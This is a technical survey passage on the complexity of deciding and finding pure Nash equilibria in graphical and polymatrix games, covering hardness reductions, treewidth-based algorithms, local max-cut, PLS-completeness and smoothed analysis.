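In all these reductions, the payoffs differ between links or the players have different actions available. Dyer and Mohanaraj showed that the problem can be hard even without such differences. They put the same symmetric zero-sum game, with at least three actions, on every link of a regular graph (one where all players have the same number of neighbours). If the two-player game is fixed and its only equilibrium is not pure, deciding whether the network has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, with the graph as the only input.

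Uniqueness is typical. Dyer and Mohanaraj show that an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs of any symmetric zero-sum game can give it a unique equilibrium. They believe the theorem also holds without this assumption. With two actions, a pure equilibrium always exists, so the problem is trivial.

The proof uses a new kind of graph colouring, called a Nash colouring, in which every player has exactly c_1 neighbours of colour 1, c_2 of colour 2, and so on, for given numbers c_i. Neighbours may share a colour. On a graph where every player has three neighbours, the pure equilibria of rock-paper-scissors are the Nash colourings with one neighbour of each colour.

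This case shows why finding such a colouring is hard. Suppose every vertex of a graph has three links. Deciding whether the links can be coloured with three colours so that no two links at the same vertex share a colour is NP-complete. Now replace each vertex with a triangle of players, and attach one of the vertex's three links to each player.

In a Nash colouring, a player's two neighbours in the triangle must have different colours. This holds for all three players, so the triangle contains each colour once. Each player's third neighbour, in another triangle, must then have the player's own colour. We can therefore solve the link-colouring problem by giving each original link the colour of the two players at its ends. Conversely, any solution of that problem gives a Nash colouring if each player takes the colour of its original link.

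For example, four players who are all linked to one another have no pure equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. Replacing each player with a triangle gives a network of twelve players that has one, because three colours are enough for the six original links. The links of the Petersen graph, which has ten vertices, cannot be coloured with three colours, so replacing each vertex with a triangle gives a network of 30 players without a pure equilibrium.

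A mixed equilibrium is easy to find in all these games, because every player can use the symmetric mixed equilibrium of the two-player game, whatever the graph.

### Players who want to differ

*Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings* (Kun, Powers and Reyzin, 2013) studies games in which each player chooses one of k colours and gets one point for each neighbour with a different colour. If all links are mutual, the number of links between players with different colours is an exact potential, so players reach an equilibrium after at most as many improving switches as there are links.

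Deciding whether a strict equilibrium exists is NP-complete for every k ≥ 2. A ring with an odd number of players and two colours has equilibria but no strict one, because a strict equilibrium would need the colours to alternate.

For k ≥ 3, the reduction starts from the problem of colouring a graph with k colours so that the two ends of every link have different colours. For each link, it adds k − 2 new players and links them to one another and to both ends, forming a group of k players who are all neighbours. If the two ends have the same colour, the group leaves some colour unused, so a new player can switch to it without losing anything and the equilibrium is not strict. If the ends have different colours, the group can use all k colours, and each member would then lose by switching. For k = 2, Kun and colleagues use a separate reduction from 3-SAT.

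With one-way links, deciding whether any equilibrium exists is NP-complete for every k ≥ 2. For two colours, Kun and colleagues start from a graph with mutual links and an even number of players. Such a graph always has an equilibrium, but it is NP-complete to decide whether it has one with equally many players on each colour. They add six players who do not influence the original ones:

- Players u and v want to differ from everyone in the graph and from each other.
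- Player w wants to differ from v.
- Three players form a one-way ring in which each wants to differ from the next. One of them also wants to differ from u and w.

If the colours in the graph are balanced, u and v choose different colours and w chooses the same colour as u. Together, u and w determine the colour of one player in the ring, and the other two can then choose colours they have no reason to change. If one colour is more common, u and v both choose the less common colour and w chooses the more common one. The influences of u and w on the ring then cancel, so at least one player in the ring always gains by switching.

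All links in this game are negative and equally weighted, and there are no biases, so the direction of the links is enough to make the problem hard. With two colours, one-way negative links can imitate positive ones. To make player i want to match j, one can add a player who wants to differ from j, and make i want to differ from that player.

### Asking for a particular equilibrium

Even when a pure equilibrium is easy to find, it can be hard to decide whether there is one in which a given player chooses a given action. Suppose we remove all the pairs P and Q from the 3-SAT game above and add one last player, who has weight 1 on each of the c clause players and a bias of 1 − c. This player prefers + exactly when every clause player plays +. The graph now has no cycles, so an equilibrium is easy to find. But the last player plays + in some equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

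Simon and Wojtczak proved that, for coordination games on acyclic graphs, deciding whether some pure equilibrium gives certain players specified colours is NP-complete, even with only three colours, equal weights and no bonuses. With two colours, the problem can be solved in linear time if the specified colour is the same for all of these players. Because all links are positive, one equilibrium gives that colour to every player who has it in any equilibrium, so checking that equilibrium is enough. If the specified colours differ between players, the problem is NP-complete again.

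Irfan and Ortiz showed that it is also NP-complete to decide whether a linear influence game has an equilibrium in which at least a given number of players play +.

### Players who only avoid their worst action

Deciding existence remains NP-complete even if we require only that no player chooses an action that is strictly worse than all their other actions. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Avoiding the Worst* for every fixed number of actions. With two actions, the requirement is the same as a pure equilibrium, but with more actions it is much weaker.

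This result is for circuit games, in which a Boolean circuit computes each player's payoff from the whole profile. In the reduction, every player gets a high payoff if the profile encodes a satisfying assignment. Otherwise, some player is always playing their worst action. These payoffs depend on many players' actions at once, and in general no sum of pairwise payoffs can reproduce them. The theorem therefore does not settle the question for polymatrix games with three or more actions. With two actions, the 3-SAT reduction above shows that deciding existence is hard.

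Ahunbay and colleagues also found an easy case that does include polymatrix games. If each player in a graphical game has at most Δ neighbours and m actions, with m ≥ e(Δ² + 1), where e is about 2.718, then some profile has every player avoiding their worst action. If all players choose their actions at random, each has at most a 1/m chance of choosing a strictly worst action, because there is at most one. Whether a player does so is independent of what happens to players more than two links away, and at most Δ² others are within two links. The Lovász local lemma, a standard result about rare and mostly independent events, then implies that with positive probability no player chooses their worst action. A randomised algorithm can find such a profile in polynomial time.

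Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete even for polymatrix games in which each player has 28 actions and at most three neighbours. To show this, one can take Irfan and Ortiz's game with at most three neighbours per player and add copies of existing actions until every player has 28. Adding copies does not affect whether a pure equilibrium exists.

Another way to relax the problem is to require best responses from only some of the players. If everyone chooses at random among m actions, on average at least 1/m of the players choose a best response. A randomised algorithm can quickly find a profile in which at least this fraction of players do so. Ahunbay and colleagues proved that, for circuit games, finding a profile is NP-hard if the required fraction is any larger than 1/m.

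## When does a tree-like interaction graph make the decision easy?

The hard games in the previous section have interaction graphs with many overlapping cycles, but the decision can be easy on simpler graphs. Suppose the players stand in a line and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the actions of the players next to them. For players i and i + 1 and each pair of actions (a, b), an algorithm can record whether players 1 to i can all play best responses when i plays a and i + 1 plays b. For each pair (b, c) for players i + 1 and i + 2, it then looks for an action a such that (a, b) was recorded as possible and b is a best response to a and c. With α actions per player, this takes about α³ checks per player. A line of 100 players with three actions each needs about 2,700 checks, although it has 3^100 action profiles.

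The method works because two neighbouring players separate everyone before them from everyone after them. Treewidth measures how well the same idea works on other graphs.

### Tree decompositions and the standard algorithm

A tree decomposition covers a graph with overlapping sets of players, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Every player is in at least one bag, and two conditions hold:

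- Any two linked players appear together in some bag.
- The bags that contain a given player form a connected part of the tree.

The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus 1, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest possible width. A tree has treewidth 1, because one bag per link is enough. A ring has treewidth 2, a k-by-k grid has treewidth k, and n players who are all linked to one another have treewidth n − 1. The pathwidth is the smallest possible width when the bags must form a line.

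Each player's equilibrium condition is a constraint on the actions of that player and everyone who influences them. A bag may contain a player without all of these others, so the standard algorithm uses a second graph, the constraint graph, which joins any two players who appear in the same constraint. If all links are mutual, these are the players at most two links apart. The algorithm has four steps:

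1. Take a tree decomposition of the interaction graph, and add to each bag everyone who influences one of its original members. This gives a tree decomposition of the constraint graph in which every constraint fits inside some bag.
2. For each bag, list all joint choices of actions by its members. Cross out a choice if it violates a constraint that fits inside the bag.
3. Pick one bag as the root and work towards it from the outermost bags. Cross out a joint choice if some adjacent bag further out has no remaining choice that agrees with it on the players they share.
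4. If the root has a remaining choice, the game has a pure equilibrium, and working back outwards finds one. Otherwise it has none.

If at most Δ others influence each player and the original decomposition has width tw, the enlarged bags have at most (Δ + 1)(tw + 1) players. Each bag has at most α^((Δ+1)(tw+1)) joint choices, which researchers usually shorten to α^((Δ+1)tw). For 1,000 players with two actions and three neighbours each, and a decomposition of width 2, each bag has at most 4,096 joint choices.

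Lampis and Lu trace this running time to two sources. Gottlob and colleagues derived it through constraint satisfaction. *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria via Markov Random Fields* (Daskalakis, 2018), a version of work published with Papadimitriou in 2006, derives it through probability. Each player gets a factor that is 1 if the player's action is a best response and a small number ε otherwise. The product of these factors is 1 exactly at the pure equilibria, so any method for finding the most likely state of a Markov random field can be used to search for one. Daskalakis also points out that the running time is still polynomial if the treewidth grows like log n, provided Δ and α are bounded. For example, with two actions and treewidth log₂ n, 2^((Δ+1)tw) equals n^(Δ+1).

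### An improvement that turned out to be wrong

In 2015 Thomas and van Leeuwen published an algorithm with a running time of α^O(tw) times a polynomial in the length of the game's description. This would have removed Δ from the exponent of the treewidth term. According to Lampis and Lu, researchers accepted it as the state of the art until they found it was flawed.

The algorithm stores each player's action and their best response to the neighbours it has already processed, but a best response also depends on the neighbours it hasn't processed yet. Lampis and Lu give an example with four players. Players 1 and 4 are always indifferent. Player 2 wants to match player 3 if players 1 and 4 agree, and to differ otherwise. Player 3 wants the opposite in each case. Whatever players 1 and 4 do, players 2 and 3 are playing matching pennies, so there is no pure equilibrium. The decomposition has two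 bags, {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. When the algorithm finishes with player 1, every choice by players 2 and 3 still looks possible, because player 4 could make it a best response for either of them. The algorithm then discards player 1's action and wrongly reports an equilibrium.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input length, where k is a parameter such as the treewidth and f is a computable function. W[1]-hard problems probably have no such algorithm, much as NP-complete problems probably have no polynomial-time one. Lampis and Lu proved that deciding whether a graphical game has a pure equilibrium is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the treewidth, even with two actions per player, so an FPT algorithm for this parameter is unlikely.

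The reduction starts from a graph with k groups of n vertices and asks whether one can choose a vertex from each group so that all the chosen vertices are adjacent to each other. For each group, about log₂ n indifferent players encode the chosen vertex in binary. For each pair of groups, a checker responds to both choices, playing 1 exactly when the two vertices are adjacent, and a matching-pennies pair rules out any equilibrium in which the checker does not play 1. The checkers and their matching-pennies pairs make up 3k(k − 1)/2 players, and every link involves at least one of them, so the treewidth is at most that number. Each checker's payoff table has on the order of n² rows, so the game's description stays short.

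Thomas and van Leeuwen also claimed a polynomial-time algorithm for all two-action graphical games. The reduction in the previous section rules this out unless P = NP, and Lampis and Lu point out that Schoenebeck and Vadhan had already proved the two-action problem NP-complete.

### A smaller exponent

Lampis and Lu improved on the standard algorithm by reducing the factor that multiplies the width in the exponent from Δ + 1 to ⌊2Δ/3 + 1⌋ for treewidth and ⌊Δ/2 + 1⌋ for pathwidth.

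| Δ | Standard algorithm | Treewidth | Pathwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 10 | 7 | 5 |

With two actions, Δ = 3 and a width of 10, the main term falls from 2^40, about a trillion, to 2^30 with a tree decomposition or 2^20, about a million, with a path decomposition.

The improvement comes from adding fewer players to each bag. We go through a path decomposition from left to right. For each player in the current bag, we add either the influencers who have already appeared or those still to come, whichever group is smaller, so we add at most half of them. When the smaller group changes, we insert an extra bag with all of the player's influencers and check the constraint there. In a tree decomposition, three branches can meet at a bag, with a third of the influencers in each, so we can leave out only a third of them.

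A related algorithm takes time α^ctw, up to polynomial factors, where ctw is the cutwidth. The cutwidth is the largest number of links across any gap when the players are arranged in a line that makes this number as small as possible, counting a mutual link twice. For players who already stand in a line, the cutwidth is 2, which matches the α² entries that the algorithm at the start of this section stores at each step.

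The results for pathwidth and cutwidth are probably optimal. Lampis and Lu proved that the base α in either running time can be lowered exactly when the pw-SETH is false. This is the conjecture that, for any ε > 0, no algorithm decides whether a logical formula of pathwidth pw is satisfiable in time (2 − ε)^pw, up to polynomial factors. For pathwidth, their proof covers odd values of Δ. For treewidth, a gap remains between the algorithm's exponent of about 2Δ/3 and the lower bound of about Δ/2 carried over from pathwidth. Few problems are known to be harder for treewidth than for pathwidth, but Lampis and Lu suspect that this is one.

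### Which graphs are easy?

The decision can also be easy when the graph has large treewidth. If a player influences nobody, one can remove that player, find an equilibrium for the others and then let the removed player choose a best response. The removal may leave other players who influence nobody, so one can repeat the step. If the graph has no directed cycles, this eventually removes every player, even when the graph is a large grid.

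Jiang and Safari (2010), in *Pure Nash Equilibria: Complete Characterization of Hard and Easy Graphical Games*, studied classes of graphs that a computer can list and that have a fixed bound on how many others influence each player. They proved that, unless FPT = W[1], deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists takes polynomial time on such a class if and only if the graphs left after all these removals have bounded treewidth. If all links are mutual, no linked player can be removed, so the condition is that the original graphs have bounded treewidth.

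The previous section's reduction from 3-SAT is consistent with this result. The games it produces have strongly connected components of at most two players, but every variable player influences a clause player, who influences a matching-pennies pair, so none of these players can be removed. Jiang and Safari's theorem is compatible with Daskalakis's polynomial-time algorithm for treewidth log n because the theorem allows the number of actions to grow with the game, while the algorithm needs that number to be bounded.

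More games become easy if we also know which players share a payoff function. In an example from Jiang and Safari, there are m left players and m right players, and each pair of a left and a right player has two further players, x and y, who respond to that pair and to each other. The treewidth is at least m. But if all left players share a payoff function, and so do all right players, all x players and all y players, it is enough to solve the four-player game with one player of each kind. If this small game has an equilibrium, the large game has one in which everyone plays the same action as the player of their kind. Conversely, in any equilibrium of the large game, the actions of a left player, a right player and their x and y form an equilibrium of the small game, because nobody else influences these four players.

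### What carries over to pairwise payoffs

These theorems are about graphical games. The algorithms also apply to polymatrix games in which every player has few neighbours, but the hardness proofs use payoff tables that are not sums of pairwise payoffs. For example, a checker in Lampis and Lu's reduction responds to the bits of two numbers according to an arbitrary graph.

For mutual links and an unlimited number of actions, however, pairwise payoffs are enough. Suppose each player on a connected graph must choose a value, and each link allows only certain pairs of values. Deciding whether suitable values exist is a constraint satisfaction problem, which one can turn into a polymatrix game on the same graph:

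- A player with d neighbours who chooses a value gets 1 for each link on which the pair of values is allowed.
- Each player also has two "failure" actions, which pay d − 1/2 whatever the neighbours do.
- On one chosen link, one player gets an extra 1/4 if both players choose the same failure action, and the other gets an extra 1/4 if they choose different ones.

A player chooses a value only if all d links allow it, since otherwise failing gives a higher payoff. If anyone fails, their neighbours fail too, and so does everyone else. The two players on the chosen link then play matching pennies, so no pure equilibrium includes a player who fails. The pure equilibria are exactly the solutions of the original problem. By a theorem of Grohe, on which Jiang and Safari also rely, such problems are easy only on classes of graphs with bounded treewidth, unless FPT = W[1]. The same therefore holds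 for polymatrix games with mutual links.

### Trees with two actions

The standard algorithm is too slow for polymatrix games, even on trees, when players can have many neighbours. In a star, one central player is linked to all the others, so the centre's constraint involves everyone and the algorithm goes through α^n joint choices.

When each player has two actions, the decision is still easy on trees. Irfan and Ortiz gave an algorithm that takes time proportional to nd, where d is the largest number of neighbours any player has. It modifies TreeNash, an algorithm that passes tables from the leaves of a tree to its root, from *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001).

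Pick any player as the root, so that everyone else has one parent, the neighbour on the way to the root. For each player i with parent j, the algorithm records which pairs (x_i, x_j) allow i and everyone below i to play best responses. To test a pair, it looks at each child k of player i:

- If neither action of k is possible when i plays x_i, the pair fails.
- If one action is possible, k must play it.
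- If both are possible, k plays the action that favours x_i, so that x_i W_ik x_k = |W_ik|.

The pair then passes exactly when x_i(h_i + W_ij x_j + Σ W_ik x_k) ≥ 0, where the sum is over the children. Letting each child favour x_i places no extra constraint on the rest of the tree, because the child affects it only through i. If any combination of the children's possible actions makes x_i a best response, this combination does.

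The three-player example from the first section is a tree with player 1 in the middle, and we take player 1 as the root. If player 1 plays +, player 2 must play − and player 3 must play +. The test gives −1 + 2 = 1, so + works. If player 1 plays −, player 2 must play + and player 3 is indifferent, so the algorithm assigns player 3 the action that favours player 1's choice, which is −. The test gives −(1 − 2) = 1, so − also works. The algorithm therefore finds both equilibria, (+, −, +) and (−, +, −).

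### Trees with three actions

A third action can make trees hard. The partition problem, a form of subset sum, asks whether one can split given positive whole numbers s_1, …, s_n into two groups with the same total. It is NP-complete. To encode it in a polymatrix game on a tree, give each number a player who chooses + or − and whom nobody influences. All these players are linked to a centre with three actions. Let S = Σ s_i x_i. The centre's actions pay:

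- "high": S
- "low": −S
- "middle": 1/2

The first two payoffs are sums over the links, and the third is a constant. Since S is a whole number, "middle" is the best response exactly when S = 0, that is, when the + and − players form two groups with equal totals. We then attach to the centre a matching-pennies pair that has a pure equilibrium only if the centre plays "middle". The whole game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when the numbers can be split equally. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 8, there is an equilibrium with the first two players on + and the third on −. If the 8 is replaced by 9, no pure equilibrium exists because S is always odd.

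With two actions, a player's choice depends only on whether a sum is above or below a threshold, so pushing the sum as far as possible in one direction is enough. A third action can be best only when the sum falls in a narrow range between those where the other two are best, and reaching that range may require an exact sum.

Two-action games become hard in the same way once the treewidth is 2. The construction replaces the centre with two players, A and B, each with a bias of 1/2. Player A has weight s_i on each number player, and B has weight −s_i. Then A prefers + when S ≥ 0, and B prefers + when S ≤ 0. A matching-pennies pair attached to each of A and B rules out equilibria in which that player does not play +, so an equilibrium again exists only if S = 0.

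Both reductions need large weights. The partition problem is only weakly NP-hard, meaning that it can be solved in polynomial time when the values of its numbers are polynomially bounded. The same holds for games on trees with a fixed number of actions. If all payoffs are polynomially bounded integers, an algorithm can add a player's children one at a time and record which combinations of total payoffs they can produce across that player's actions.

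If the number of actions can grow with the game, small weights do not make the decision easy. In *Hedonic Games and Treewidth Revisited*, Hanaka and Lampis (2022) studied games in which players form coalitions and each player's payoff is the sum of their weights on the other members of their coalition. An outcome is stable if no player wants to join another coalition or be alone. With n players, this is a polymatrix game in which each player chooses a coalition by picking one of n + 1 colours, so at least one colour is always free for a player who wants to be alone. They proved that deciding whether a stable outcome exists is NP-complete on stars, even for small weights.

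The reduction is from the problem of deciding whether 3n numbers s_i, each strictly between T/4 and T/2 and with total nT, can be divided into n triples that each sum to T. The centre gets T from a helper who always wants to join it. It would gain 2T from each of n further players and lose s_i from the player representing each number s_i, but all these players avoid the centre. The centre stays with the helper only if joining any other coalition would give it at most T. This requires every other coalition to contain exactly one of the n further players, together with players whose numbers sum to exactly T.

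If both the degree Δ and the treewidth tw are small, these coalition games are easy again, even with an unlimited number of coalitions. Coalitions that are far enough apart can share a colour, so about Δ·tw colours are enough, and the running time is (Δ·tw)^O(Δ·tw), up to polynomial factors.

### Finding the cheapest equilibrium

Even when a pure equilibrium always exists, choosing among the equilibria can be hard on a tree. Lampis (2021), in *Minimum Stable Cut and Treewidth*, considers two-action games with mutual, symmetric links in which all players want to differ from their neighbours. These games have a potential, so a pure equilibrium exists. The task is to find one that minimises the total weight of the cut, which is the set of links between players with different actions.

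This is weakly NP-hard even on trees in which no two players are more than four links apart. Take numbers s_1, …, s_n with total 2B. For each s_i, link the centre to a middle player and that middle player to a leaf, giving both links weight s_i. In every equilibrium the leaves differ from their neighbours, which contributes 2B to the cut. The centre must also differ from middle players with a total weight of at least B. Every equilibrium cut therefore has weight at least 3B, and some equilibrium reaches 3B if and only if the numbers can be split into two groups that each total B.

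For whole-number weights of at most W, Lampis solves the problem in time (ΔW)^O(tw), up to polynomial factors. For each player in a bag, the algorithm stores the player's action and the total weight of links to processed neighbours with the same action. When a player leaves the bag for good, this total is complete, so the algorithm can check that the player would not gain by switching actions. A bag therefore does not have to contain all of a player's neighbours. If the algorithm instead stores the sum of W_ij x_j over the processed neighbours, it can decide, for any two-action polymatrix game with whole-number weights, whether a pure equilibrium exists.

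Another algorithm takes time 2^O(Δ·tw), up to factors polynomial in n and log W. It uses enlarged bags, as in the standard algorithm, and can handle very large weights when players have few neighbours. Lampis proved that neither exponent can be much smaller, even for pathwidth, unless one can solve 3-SAT with n variables and m clauses in time 2^o(n+m), which most researchers think impossible. If one requires only that no player can increase the weight of their cut links by more than a factor of 1 + ε, an algorithm can find a cut no heavier than the lightest one at an exact equilibrium in time (tw/ε)^O(tw), up to polynomial factors.

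### Mixed equilibria on paths and trees

A line of players is the easiest case for pure equilibria, but computing a mixed equilibrium is hard even there. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani proved in *Path Polymatrix Games Are PPAD-hard* that finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard for polymatrix games on trees with at most 20 actions per player, and on paths with at most 400. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution because of a fixed-point argument like the one behind Nash's theorem, and most researchers believe that its hardest problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. With 400 actions per player, the method for pure equilibria on a line takes only about 64 million checks per player, however long the line is.

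The difference is that a pure action is one of finitely many choices, while a mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, which can encode numbers. In the proof for trees, each player along a path carries out all the operations at one level of an arithmetic circuit. The circuit computes a function from a square to itself, and an equilibrium gives a fixed point of that function. For mixed strategies, Kearns, Littman and Singh's tables would likewise need an entry for every possible probability.

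Deligkas and colleagues report that Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg had already found a polynomial-time algorithm for two-action games on paths and rings. *Computing Exact Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* (Lucca, Irfan and Ortiz, 2026) gives a quadratic-time algorithm for polymatrix games on paths and a polynomial-time one for caterpillars, which are paths with single players attached. These algorithms presumably assume two actions, since the 20-action games of Deligkas and colleagues are also played on caterpillars.

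Approximate mixed equilibria are easier to find. Ortiz and Irfan (2016), in *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations*, gave an algorithm for trees that finds a mixed profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the polymatrix game and 1/ε if the number of actions is bounded and payoffs are suitably scaled. The algorithm rounds both the probabilities and the payoffs to a grid, so its running time no longer grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. It applies to the three-action trees that encode the partition problem, where deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete.

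## How long does it take to find a pure equilibrium that must exist?

In a game with an exact potential, players who keep making improving switches always reach a pure equilibrium, but they might pass through a large share of the profiles first. The number of switches depends mainly on the weights.

### Local max-cut

Suppose each player chooses + or −, and each link between players i and j has a weight w_ij. Both players get w_ij if their choices differ and nothing if they match. The choices divide the players into the two sides of a cut, and the potential is the total weight of the links that cross it. A pure equilibrium is a cut whose weight no player can increase by switching sides alone. Finding such a cut is called the local max-cut problem.

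In the notation of the first section, the cut game is the two-action game with W_ij = W_ji = −w_ij/2 and no biases. A negative w_ij gives a positive link, so the cut game covers every two-action game with symmetric weights and no biases. To represent biases as well, we add one extra player and replace each bias h_i with a link of weight h_i between player i and the extra player. Without biases, swapping everyone's action turns one equilibrium into another, so we can always choose an equilibrium in which the extra player plays +. The other players then face the original biases.

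Four players are in a line, joined by links of weight 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. Everyone starts on +, and at each step the leftmost player who can gain by switching does so.

| Step | Who switches | Profile | Weight of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | (+, +, +, +) | 0 |
| 1 | player 1 | (−, +, +, +) | 1 |
| 2 | player 2 | (−, −, +, +) | 2 |
| 3 | player 1 | (+, −, +, +) | 3 |
| 4 | player 3 | (+, −, −, +) | 4 |
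| 5 | player 2 | (+, +, −, +) | 5 |
| 6 | player 1 | (−, +, −, +) | 6 |

Every link now crosses the cut, so nobody can gain. If player 2 had switched first and player 4 second, two steps would have been enough. On a line of n players with weights 1, 2, 3 and so on, the leftmost-first rule takes n(n − 1)/2 steps, because each new player who switches sets off another round of switches to the left.

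### Equal weights are fast

If all links have weight 1, this is the two-colour game of Kun and colleagues, which ends after at most m improving switches in a network with m links. If the weights are larger whole numbers, each improving switch still adds at least 1 to the weight of the cut, so the number of switches is at most the sum of the weights. Players therefore reach an equilibrium quickly whenever the weights are polynomially bounded.

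Biases make little difference, even if they are arbitrary real numbers. Suppose W_ij = W_ji is 1, −1 or 0 for every pair. The neighbours' contribution Σ W_ij x_j is then always a whole number, so we can move any bias that lies strictly between two whole numbers to the midpoint without affecting any player's preferences. If the size of a bias exceeds the player's number of neighbours d_i, we can also reduce it to d_i + 1/2, since the player always chooses the same action. After these changes, each improving switch raises the potential by at least 1, and the potential always lies between −(3m + n/2) and 3m + n/2, so there are at most 6m + n switches.

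Dyer and Mohanaraj prove sharper bounds for networks with the same symmetric two-action game on every link. Best responses reach an equilibrium in at most 3m − n steps if players want to differ from their neighbours, 3m steps if they want to match, and n steps if one action is always better. They also show that finding an equilibrium is P-complete for some of these games, so parallel computers probably cannot speed it up dramatically.

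For a fixed number of actions r and a symmetric payoff matrix, Dyer and Mohanaraj show that the number of best-response steps is still polynomial in n. The original payoffs may differ by tiny amounts, so they look for a matrix with the same best responses in which, for every combination of neighbours' actions, the better of two actions has a payoff at least 1 higher than the other. These requirements are linear inequalities in the matrix entries, and they have a solution whose entries are bounded in terms of r and the largest number of neighbours. With this matrix, each step raises the sum of all payoffs by at least 2, and the sum stays within a range of polynomial size.

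### Arbitrary weights are hard

When the weights can be very large, their sum is no longer a useful bound, since a weight of 2^100 takes only about 100 binary digits to write down. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that local max-cut is PLS-complete. Lampis reports a result of Fotakis and colleagues that the problem remains PLS-complete when each player has a single number and the weight of a link is the product of its two players' numbers.

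Cai and Daskalakis (2011) showed that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete for polymatrix games in which both players on each link always get equal payoffs, a class that includes the cut game. If mixed equilibria are also allowed, the problem is in both PLS and PPAD, so it cannot be complete for either class unless one contains the other.

Local max-cut is hard even when each player has few neighbours.

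| Most neighbours per player | Improvement sequences | Finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | at most on the order of n² steps | polynomial time |
| 4 | exponentially long from some starting points, whoever switches | unknown |
| 5 | exponentially long from some starting points, whoever switches | PLS-complete |

Poljak proved the bound for three neighbours, and Monien and Tscheuschner constructed the slow examples with four. Elsässer and Tscheuschner proved PLS-completeness for five in *Settling the complexity of local max-cut (almost) completely* (2010). Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy report in *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (2026) that the case of four neighbours was still open in October 2026. *Complexity of Local Search for Euclidean Clustering Problems* (2023) shows that the problem with five neighbours remains PLS-complete in a "distinct" version, where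 no switch leaves the weight of the cut unchanged, so ties are not the source of the difficulty.

For games with more actions, Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos (2022) prove in *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-hard on networks where each player has k actions and at most k + 3 neighbours, and wants to differ from those neighbours.

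These thresholds apply to games without biases. A bias acts like one more link, and with biases some improvement sequences are exponentially long even when players have at most three neighbours.

### What PLS-completeness means

A polynomial-time algorithm for a PLS-complete problem would give one for every problem in PLS, and most researchers think that no such algorithm exists. If they are right, no method can find an equilibrium in polynomial time in the worst case, even if it does not follow improving switches. This does not imply that typical games are hard.

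Some improvement sequences are provably exponentially long, without any assumption about PLS. In Monien and Tscheuschner's networks, where the number of players is proportional to n, every improvement sequence from a certain starting cut includes a player who switches 2^(n+1) times, whatever rule chooses who switches next. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (Michel and Scott, 2023) gives smaller and simpler networks with the same property, using chains of eight-player units instead of 28-player units.

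Although the players' own step-by-step improvement is slow on these networks, an equilibrium is easy to find. Both families have small treewidth, so one can maximise the potential directly by working through a tree decomposition. The potential is a sum over links, so a bag does not need to contain all of a player's neighbours, and with α actions per player each bag has at most α^(tw+1) joint choices.

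Heimann and colleagues give an extreme example of this with players in a line. Each player has five actions, and both players on each link get equal payoffs from it. For 2n + 1 players, there is a starting profile from which exactly one improving switch is available at every step, and the players need 2^(n+3) − 7 switches to reach an equilibrium. With 41 players, that is 8,388,601, while an algorithm that maximises the potential along the line needs only about a thousand additions and comparisons. With two actions, every improvement sequence on a line has at most on the order of n² steps. With three or four actions, some sequences are exponentially long, but nobody knows whether there is a starting profile from which every sequence is exponentially long.

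### The order of switches

In the four-player line, reaching an equilibrium took two switches or six, depending on their order. On other networks the gap can be exponential. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents for local search* (Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues, 2026) constructs a two-action game on a "windmill", a set of triangles that all share one central player. With 40 triangles and 81 players, the longest improvement sequence it describes has 10,485,751 switches, but from any starting profile some sequence reaches an equilibrium within 242 switches. Each additional pair of triangles roughly doubles the long sequence and adds twelve switches to the bound on the short one.

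The table gives the worst cases for two-action games with symmetric weights and any biases. Most of them come from a compilation by Cohen and colleagues. The third column assumes that the player with the largest gain always switches next.

| Interaction graph with n players | Longest sequence | Largest gain first | Shortest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | order of n² | 2(n − 1) | n |
| Tree | n(n + 1)/2 | order of n² | n |
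| Only stars and single players remain after removing one player | exponential | at least order of n² | at most 3n − 1 |
| Pathwidth 2 | exponential | exponential | unknown |
| Pathwidth 4 | exponential | exponential | exponential |

The last row comes from Michel and Scott's networks. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) calculated the pathwidth of these networks in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*. They also give an example with pathwidth 3 in which every sequence from one starting point is exponentially long. Its potential includes terms that depend on three players at once, so it isn't the potential of a polymatrix game. They conjecture that no such example exists with pathwidth 2. The conjecture covers only two actions per player, since Heimann and colleagues' five-action example is on a line, which has pathwidth 1.

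### Slightly random weights

In practice, improvement usually reaches an equilibrium quickly. Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced to explain the speed of the simplex method for linear programming, offers an explanation. It considers how many steps improvement takes when an adversary chooses the game and small random noise then changes its weights. In the usual model, each weight is an independent random number between −1 and 1 whose probability density is at most φ. If φ is 1/2, the weights are uniformly random, and as φ grows, the adversary can fix them more precisely.

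When each player has at most Δ neighbours, noise helps because it makes very small gains unlikely. A player's gain from switching is the sum of the weights on that player's links, each with a plus or minus sign that depends on the neighbours' actions. For any fixed choice of signs, the gain lies between 0 and ε with probability at most φε. There are n players and at most 2^Δ choices of signs for each, so if ε = 1/(φn²2^Δ), then with probability at least 1 − 1/n, every improving switch gains more than ε. The weights of any two cuts differ by at most m, so improvement then takes at most φmn²2^Δ steps, in whatever order the players switch. This is polynomial if Δ grows no faster than log n.

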